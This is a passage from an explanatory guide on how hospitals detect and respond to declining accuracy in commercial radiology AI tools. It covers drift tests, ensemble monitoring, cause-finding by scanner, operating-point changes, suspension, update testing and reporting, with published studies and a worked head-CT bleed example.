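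A hospital could easily need a year or more, rather than three weeks, to be sure that sensitivity to emboli had fallen by three points. Such a fall would add only about 39 misses in 15 months, or one every 12 days, and would raise the overall disagreement rate by about a tenth.

Reviewing disagreements can help patients even if the tool never changes. In 29 of the 111 cases that only the tool had flagged, the system sent an alert because the radiologist had not engaged with the result. Four of those patients had an embolism that the radiologist had not reported.

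Overrides, where a radiologist rejects the tool's result, are quicker to collect than reports if the viewing software records them, but harder to interpret. At Mayo, the number of responses to one tool's results rose sharply because a new user was clicking on those results by mistake while looking for results from another tool.

In the FAMOS trial, readers accepted or rejected the tools' results on 180 chest X-rays over ten sessions. At one trust, the modelled acceptance rate rose from about 70% to 83%. Of the four readers there, one accepted more results over time, another accepted fewer, and none crossed the limits on their individual chart. Luis and colleagues had no reference standard for these X-rays, so they could not tell whether the rise was justified.

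Measured accuracy is the only signal that shows degradation directly, but it requires reliable diagnoses for enough patients. The other signals are most useful for deciding when to collect those diagnoses.

### Detecting drift from the images

A change in the images can be too subtle for metadata to record. Image-based drift detection compares the images themselves, without needing to know who had disease:

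1. The hospital collects a baseline set of images from a period when the tool was working well, and a recent set.
2. A neural network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called features. One common type, an autoencoder, learns to produce a list from which it can roughly reconstruct the image.
3. A statistical measure compares the two sets of features. Maximum mean discrepancy, for example, calculates how similar the images are within each set and between the sets:

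   discrepancy² = average similarity within baseline + average similarity within recent − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If both sets come from the same distribution, the result should be close to zero.
4. Software shuffles the images between the sets many times, repeating the calculation each time. If the real discrepancy is larger than at least 95% of the shuffled ones, the test reports drift.

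*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024) was an early systematic test of this approach. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues used 239,235 chest X-rays taken at a Canadian hospital group between 2016 and 2020, and a research model for detecting 14 findings. They reduced each X-ray to 512 features and applied the test to those features, to the model's 14 outputs, and to both together.

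The arrival of COVID-19 provided a real change to detect. The combined test detected both the start and the end of the first wave, with some delay, but the model's average AUC barely changed, so the drift had not measurably degraded performance.

The researchers also created artificial changes by adding more patients of one type to the recent set. Average measures of accuracy again stayed fairly stable, changing by less than 3% when the researchers altered the mix of hospital sites. The drift test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it did not detect an increase in patients over 65 until it reached 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference, and they warn that such tests may protect some groups of patients better than others.

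The test also needed many images. It detected a 40% increase in male patients with 4,000 images in each set, but with 500 it did not detect even the largest increase tested. The example hospital would need four months to collect 4,000 head CTs, and a practice with 100 scans a month would need more than three years.

Testing the model's outputs alone worked nearly as well as testing images and outputs together, which is encouraging for hospitals with little computing expertise. If a supplier provides scores for several findings, a hospital may gain little from compressing the images as well.

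### When drift and accuracy move apart

The stable AUC during the pandemic is weaker evidence of stable accuracy than it appears. It was an average over 14 findings, and performance on individual findings was more likely to change than the average, so a serious decline in one finding might have gone unnoticed. The labels also came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues point out that drift can affect such labels too.

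In other experiments, drift did coincide with a fall in accuracy. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a research model that checks the position of feeding tubes on chest X-rays. The researchers trained versions of it on one group of images, then switched to another that differed in X-ray machine manufacturer, patient age or hospital department. The distribution of scores shifted, most clearly with a new manufacturer, and AUC fell every time. The images were real, but the researchers arranged the changes and made them more abrupt than most hospitals would experience.

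The difference between the two sets of results is to be expected, because not every change in the images affects a model's performance. If more of the X-rays come from young patients, the features will change, but a model that reads young patients' X-rays well will perform as well as before. A machine from a different manufacturer, however, may alter details the model depends on. A test of the images alone also cannot detect a faulty update to the AI tool or a change in what clinicians count as disease. Dolin and colleagues therefore treat a change in the data and a loss of performance as separate questions, each needing its own statistical test.

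Later work has made drift detection easier to run but has not shown that it predicts a decline in the performance of commercial tools. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* combined image features with control charts and simulated 60 days of monitoring at 100 images a day. The method detected a switch from adults' to children's chest X-rays and a switch from one public dataset to another, but both are much larger changes than a routine software upgrade.

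In the FAMOS trial, Luis and colleagues looked for unusual individual X-rays rather than a shift in the whole set. They flagged 78 of 898 images, mostly because of poor positioning, implants or artefacts. They had set the threshold so that slightly under 10% of images would exceed it, so the number flagged means little. A radiographer could correct some of these problems by repeating the X-ray, so the check is useful for quality control even if it does not reveal drift.

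An image-based alarm is therefore a good reason to measure accuracy again, but not to switch a tool off. It is also little help in finding the cause. Kore and colleagues say no trustworthy automated method exists for explaining what has drifted, so staff still have to search the metadata and the scanner's software history.

### Checking a tool against other models

A hospital can also compare a commercial tool with other AI models that do the same job. Fang and colleagues at Stanford call their version an ensemble monitoring model. They trained five neural networks to detect bleeds, using 18,370 head CTs from a public dataset, and ran them alongside an FDA-cleared detector. The method needs only a yes-or-no answer from the commercial tool.

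For each scan, the system counts how many of the five networks agree with the tool. If the tool flags a bleed and no more than two agree, the radiologist receives a warning to have less confidence in the flag. If the tool reports no bleed, the warning appears only when all five disagree. Full agreement tells the radiologist to have more confidence. The results for 2,919 scans were:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
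|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with the tool | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one network disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The tool was wrong on 592 scans, and at least one network disagreed with it on 77% of those. Of these errors, 532 were missed bleeds, out of 1,315 bleeds in all, so the tool's sensitivity on these scans was only about 60%. All five networks also missed 117 of those 532 bleeds, so the system would have advised the radiologist to be more confident in a wrong answer. Most of these shared errors involved very small bleeds or features that closely resembled blood.

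The researchers resampled the scans to create three levels of prevalence and calculated how much accuracy would improve, relative to the tool alone, if radiologists corrected every error that a warning pointed to:

| Prevalence | Gain for flagged scans | False alarms for flagged scans | Gain for unflagged scans | False alarms for unflagged scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
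| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

At the example hospital's prevalence of 5%, warnings about unflagged scans lead to roughly three needless reviews for each missed bleed they correct. Fang and colleagues consider this a poor trade-off, which is too pessimistic if a missed bleed matters much more than a few minutes of a radiologist's time. But the assumption that radiologists correct every error is optimistic, particularly for bleeds small enough for the commercial tool to miss.

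Building the networks is the main obstacle for most hospitals. Performance improved with more training scans up to about 10,000, and each new use needs its own labelled set. In a later policy brief, Fang and colleagues report that the method worked less well for some sex, age and racial groups. The same Stanford lab has since trained a model on the hospital's own scans and reports, without structured labels, to find bleeds that a detector missed. It used 4,648 head CTs, according to AuntMinnie's *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures*.

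The test used a commercial tool's real errors, which few other studies of monitoring methods have done. But it assessed scans one at a time and did not follow the tool through a change. The researchers suggest, but have not tested, tracking the level of agreement by day, week or month, so that a drop would signal a possible decline in the tool. Agreement could also stay high if a new scanner made the tool and the five networks worse in the same way. Slides published by the FDA on monitoring generative AI list a similar weakness, which is that an ensemble may not detect drift unless someone retrains it.

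## Responding when a threshold is crossed

When a tool's performance crosses a threshold, the hospital first checks that the drop is real and protects patients while staff look for the cause. It then chooses a remedy, tests it, puts the tool back into use and tells others what happened. Usually only the manufacturer can change the software, but the hospital controls which scans go to the tool, which patients it covers and whether to use it.

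### Checking the signal and protecting patients

Suppose the example hospital reviews its bleed tool at the end of July 2026, after 100 bleeds, and counts 19 misses. The hospital investigates at 16 misses and suspends the tool at 20.

Staff check the labels first. A radiologist who hasn't seen the original reports re-reads the 19 scans and finds that one shows no bleed, which leaves 18 misses among 99 bleeds. The language model that sorts the reports had misread a phrase. Staff also confirm that nobody has changed the language model or the report template since the last review, because either change could create apparent misses. A tool with a true sensitivity of 90% would miss 18 or more of 99 bleeds only about 1% of the time, so the tool's sensitivity has probably fallen.

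Patients need protection before anyone knows the cause. The main danger from a faulty triage tool is delay, so radiographers can start phoning the radiologist about urgent-looking scans straight away. If radiologists have come to rely on the tool, someone should also re-read a sample of recent scans that both the tool and the reporting radiologist classified as normal.

### Finding the cause

Next, staff divide the misses by scanner:

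| Scanner | Bleeds | Missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33 | 3 | 91% |
| B | 33 | 12 | 64% |
| C | 33 | 3 | 91% |

If the tool worked equally well on all three scanners, one scanner would account for 12 or more of the 18 misses only about 0.5% of the time. Scanner B might serve different patients, so staff also compare its results with those from the spring, when the tool missed 3 of 33 bleeds on that scanner.

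The hospital's inventory lists two recent changes, new software on scanner B on 2 June and version 3.2 of the tool on 9 June. Scanner B imaged only about four bleeds in the week between them, too few to show which change was responsible. The scanner software is the likelier cause because version 3.2 runs on images from all three scanners, but version 3.2 might perform poorly only on the images from scanner B's new software.

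The hospital can check whether the tool has changed by re-running a fixed set of archived scans, kept with the tool's original results. A locked tool should flag the same scans every time, so a different result means that the tool or its settings have changed. Staff can also ask the supplier to run recent scans through the previous version.

| Old images, new version | New images, old version | Likely cause |
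|---|---|---|
| Same results as before | Still poor | The images or patients changed |
| Worse than before | Good | The tool's update |
| Same results as before | Good | The new version copes badly with the new images |
| Worse than before | Still poor | Both changes did harm |

Suppose the results match the top row. The scanner's new software smooths the images, and small bleeds fade into their surroundings.

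Investigators can easily stop this search too early. Cook and colleagues traced failures of Mayo Clinic's artery-outlining tool to new photon-counting CT machines, then kept looking and found that the tool worked on some scans from those machines. They could therefore exclude only images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or with slices thinner than 0.5 mm, instead of every scan from the new machines.

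Poor performance is sometimes unrelated to the equipment. AuntMinnie's *Does radiology AI need more clinical validation?* describes a spine-fracture tool with a sensitivity of 54.9%. The tool's performance did not vary significantly with imaging location, scanner model or the reason for the scan. Its sensitivity did vary with the patient's age and the type of fracture, and old fractures were overrepresented among those it missed. Changing the scanner settings would probably have done little to improve its sensitivity.

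A change in prevalence is harder to distinguish from a change in the images, because both alter the tool's scores. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, propose a method that doesn't require knowing who has the disease:

1. Compare recent images, and the model's scores for them, with a reference set from before the change.
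2. If they differ, estimate the new prevalence from the scores.
3. Resample the reference set so that it has the same prevalence.
4. Compare the images again. If the difference has gone, prevalence explains it. If it remains, the images or the patients have changed, perhaps along with prevalence.

The researchers tested the method on public collections of chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, creating the changes by choosing which images to include. With 250 mammography examinations, scores alone revealed 25% of scanner changes, while comparing image features extracted by a trained network revealed at least 80%. The study used research models, so the method's value for a commercial tool in live use is still unknown.

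Confusing the two causes can lead to the wrong remedy. In the example hospital's quiet month, flags fell from 102 to 77 because there were fewer bleeds. If staff had lowered the operating point to get back to 102, at least 23 of the 25 added flags would have been false, because the tool had missed only two bleeds.

### Remedies and who can apply them

| Remedy | Who can apply it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
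| Repair the data feed | Hospital IT staff or the platform company | Staff time, and re-running the scans that went missing |
| Restore the scanning protocol | Radiographers and medical physicists, with radiologists' agreement | Loss of whatever the new protocol improved |
| Move the operating point | The hospital if the product allows it, otherwise the supplier | More misses or more false flags |
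| Restrict use to certain scanners or patients | Hospital | No help with the excluded scans, and staff must remember which they are |
| Retrain the model | Manufacturer | Labelled scans, months of work and possibly a new regulatory review |
| Return to an earlier version | Usually the supplier | Loss of the update's improvements |
| Suspend the tool | Hospital | Loss of all the tool's benefits |

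A hospital that alters a cleared product could take on some of the manufacturer's legal duties. Mayo had more freedom because it built its own tools, and it began developing a new model for the photon-counting scans.

Simpler remedies often work just as well. When a scan type was renamed, Mayo's tool for mapping nerve pathways stopped receiving those scans, and IT staff requested individual runs until the team had rewritten the routing rules. At the example hospital, the obvious remedy is to restore scanner B's old image settings. Radiologists may prefer the new, smoother images, but a CT scanner can usually produce more than one set of images from the same scan, so the hospital could send the old kind to the tool and the new kind to the radiologists.

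### What a new operating point can fix

Moving the operating point helps when a tool's scores have shifted but it still ranks scans correctly. It doesn't help when the tool can no longer tell scans with a bleed from scans without one. The table shows both problems on scanner B, which produces about 17 scans with a bleed and 317 without one each month. The table assumes that the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread.

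| Situation | Sensitivity | Specificity | False flags a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scanner's upgrade | 90% | 94% | 19 |
| All scores shift down | 64% | 99% | 2 |
| Same shift, lower operating point | 90% | 94% | 19 |
| Tool separates the groups less well | 64% | 94% | 19 |
| Same loss, lower operating point | 90% | 74% | 84 |

The number of false flags helps staff tell which problem they have. If false flags fall as misses rise, the scores have probably shifted, and a lower operating point may be enough. If false flags stay at 19, as they do at the example hospital, lowering the operating point to catch about four more bleeds a month would add about 65 false flags.

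The Grampian mammography upgrade mostly shifted the scores, so new operating points removed most of the excess recalls. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* describes a way to correct such shifts without any diagnoses, by adjusting the scores from a new scanner until their distribution matches that of the old one. On one of three unfamiliar mammography scanners, the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) rose from 0.295 to 0.651. On the other two it hardly changed, because the correction mainly reduced one kind of error while increasing the other.

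Mammograms from about 250 women were enough for the adjustment, so a busy screening service could collect them quickly. But the tests were simulations, and some of the researchers worked for Kheiron. A hospital would also need access to the tool's scores, and Roschewitz and colleagues warn that this type of correction fails when prevalence has changed.

Changing the threshold was not enough in the Swiss screening programme, because each change reduced one kind of error and increased the other. When Blum and colleagues lowered the threshold for the Philips machine from 23 to 16, they found four more cancers but also got about 190 more false flags. Raising the threshold for the Siemens machine from 23 to 37 removed about 1,250 false flags but missed two more cancers.

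The researchers chose the thresholds that gave the highest Youden index, which weights sensitivity and specificity equally. A programme that considers a missed cancer much worse than a false flag would choose lower thresholds. Separate thresholds can also confuse radiologists who see the scores, since a score of 20 would be suspicious on the Philips machine but not on the Siemens one.

Hospitals often have to move an operating point before they know which patients had the disease. In London, Kelly and colleagues adjusted Google's system using recall rates, aiming for a rate no more than two percentage points above the first human reader's. The system met that target at one service, but at the other it still recalled 10% of women, compared with 4.7% for the reader. The researchers expect new operating points to compensate for moderate drift, but think large changes in the images may require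 retraining.

### Suspension and restart

Switching off a tool can harm patients if staff depend on it. When Mayo's artery-outlining tool failed, the median time to produce an outline rose from 19 minutes to 44. The effect could be much larger in breast screening if AI replaced one of the two human readers, which Kelly and colleagues estimate would cut readers' time by 32%. A service that had reduced its staff to match would need 47% more reading time as soon as it suspended the tool.

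A partial suspension is often safer than a full one, which would give up all of the 41 or so bleeds a month that the example hospital's tool still brings forward. The hospital could keep the tool on scanners A and C and move every head CT from scanner B, about 11 a day, to the top of the reading list. If the radiologists couldn't manage that many, it might be better to keep the tool on scanner B as well and warn staff not to assume that an unflagged scan shows no bleed.

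EU hospitals are due to be legally required to suspend risky tools from August 2028, but they need a plan before then. Health Data Management recommends deciding who can switch the tool off, who can override a single result and who can declare the tool safe to restart. It also suggests testing the plan with drills. Drills would help because staff who have used a triage tool for three years may never have worked a night shift without it.

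Before restarting the tool, the hospital should test the remedy on new scans. Suppose it restores scanner B's old settings and runs the tool silently there for a month, collecting 17 bleeds. It will accept the remedy if the tool misses no more than three. A tool back at 90% sensitivity would pass 92% of the time, and one still at 64% would pass 9% of the time. The test would catch most failed repairs but could miss a smaller remaining loss of sensitivity, so staff should keep reviewing scanner B separately for several months.

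### Testing after planned updates

Hospitals usually know when a scanner or tool is due for an update, so they can prepare for many changes. The Royal College of Radiologists advises comparing results from before and after every update. In its lung nodule example, an update changed the measured nodule size enough to alter follow-up in about 20% of patients.

That comparison doesn't show which version was right, but inconsistent measurements are a problem either way. If the old version measured a nodule last year and the new one measures it today, the nodule may appear to have grown when only the software has changed. Staff should re-measure the earlier scan with the new version before comparing the two scans.

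The best way to test an update to the tool is to run both versions on the same scans. Suppose the old version finds 90 of 100 bleeds and the new one finds 81, missing 10 that the old version found and finding 1 that the old version missed. If the versions were equally good, a result at least this unfavourable to the new one would occur only about 0.6% of the time. If the same totals came from two separate groups of 100 patients with bleeds, that probability would be roughly 4%, which is much weaker evidence.

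A scanner upgrade needs a different test, because archived scans don't show how images look after the upgrade. If possible, the hospital should upgrade one scanner first and compare the AI's flag rate and scores on its scans with those on scans from the other scanners. Staggered upgrades made the cause much easier to identify in Grampian.

University Hospitals Cleveland Medical Center made a comparison of this kind after its supplier updated a tool that scores calcium in the heart's arteries, a sign of heart disease risk. *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery* (Carey) describes how the hospital ran the tool in the background on CT scans from lung cancer screening. The supplier replaced version 1.3 with version 1.4 under a predetermined change control plan and promoted the new version as better at detecting stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open.

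Staff ran both versions on scans from 110 patients in November 2025. Stent detection had improved as promised. The new version identified 8 of 10 known stents, while the old one identified none. But in patients without stents, the average calcium score fell from 452.7 to 288.5. Eighteen cases moved from moderate to minimal calcium, and one moved from severe to minimal.

Radiologists preferred the old version's results in most cases, and the hospital stopped relying on the new one. According to Carey, reverting "has not been automatic", and the hospital was still discussing the next step with the supplier when it presented the findings. A hospital might therefore want its contract to guarantee access to the previous version for several months after each update.

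The conference report mentions no independent measurement of calcium, so the evidence that the new scores were too low rests on the radiologists' judgement. Even so, a drop of more than a third is too large to ignore, since some patients might miss preventive treatment. An update can also improve one function while making another worse, so a hospital needs to test the function it uses.

### A documented withdrawal

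Hospitals seldom publish accounts of withdrawing a tool. *Implementing an AI algorithm in the clinical setting* describes a stroke tool that one hospital dropped because of false alarms, and *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* reports that monitoring led a large health system to replace some AI tools and retire others. No published account appears to describe a hospital suspending a commercial imaging tool because its accuracy gradually declined. The Cleveland account comes closest, but the change there came with an update.

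The fullest account comes from Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands, which tried Nicolab's StrokeViewer, the tool that found 69.1% of blocked brain arteries, throughout 2021. Van Leeuwen and colleagues also tracked how often staff opened the results and surveyed staff three times. Use fluctuated but declined over the year. Staff rated their confidence in diagnosing blockages at 7.9 out of 10 in every survey, so the tool had not made them more confident. In the last survey, 7 of 17 respondents wanted to keep it, 5 did not, and the others were neutral or wanted it for other purposes.

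Radboud stopped using the tool to detect blockages because of its limited sensitivity, the pattern of use, the survey results and its price, which insurers did not reimburse. The tool missed 30.9% of blockages, while published estimates of the miss rate for radiologists range from 6% to 20%.

The decision was reasonable, but the evaluation could not show whether the tool had helped radiologists. A tool that misses more blockages than radiologists do can still help if it finds some that they miss, and in a study at another centre this tool detected some that clinicians had missed. Radboud had also chosen not to send the results to its image archive, so radiologists had to open them in a web browser, which may have reduced use. A hospital considering withdrawal should first check whether better integration with its own systems would solve the problem.

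*Recognising errors in radiology AI implementation* warns that after a hospital withdraws a tool, patient data may remain in the product and the supplier may still have access to hospital systems. The hospital should close that access but keep its own copy of the tool's results, in case someone later needs to investigate a missed diagnosis.

### Reporting problems voluntarily

Through voluntary reports, other hospitals can learn about faults that the law doesn't require anyone to report. ECRI has run a free, confidential network for problems with medical devices since 1972, and in August 2026 it added a route for reporting AI errors, including those that staff caught before they reached a patient. Its experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they find. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI alerts manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators.

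ECRI's chief executive said in November that the network had begun to receive AI reports, but ECRI does not appear to have published a count or any findings about imaging tools. It has published a survey of 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not and 35% were unsure. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

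These percentages are not error rates, and they may have little bearing on radiology, because the AI tools that respondents encountered most often were scribes that write up consultations. The large share who were unsure is more informative, because people can't report errors they don't recognise. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* says that adverse event reporting alone is probably insufficient for monitoring AI, since reporting rates for medical devices are typically low.

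Hospitals can make their reports more useful by including the tool's version, the scanner model and its software version, and the number of cases checked and missed. If the example hospital reports that misses rose from 3 in 33 to 12 in 33 after a named scanner upgrade, any hospital with the same scanner and tool can check its scans for the same fault.
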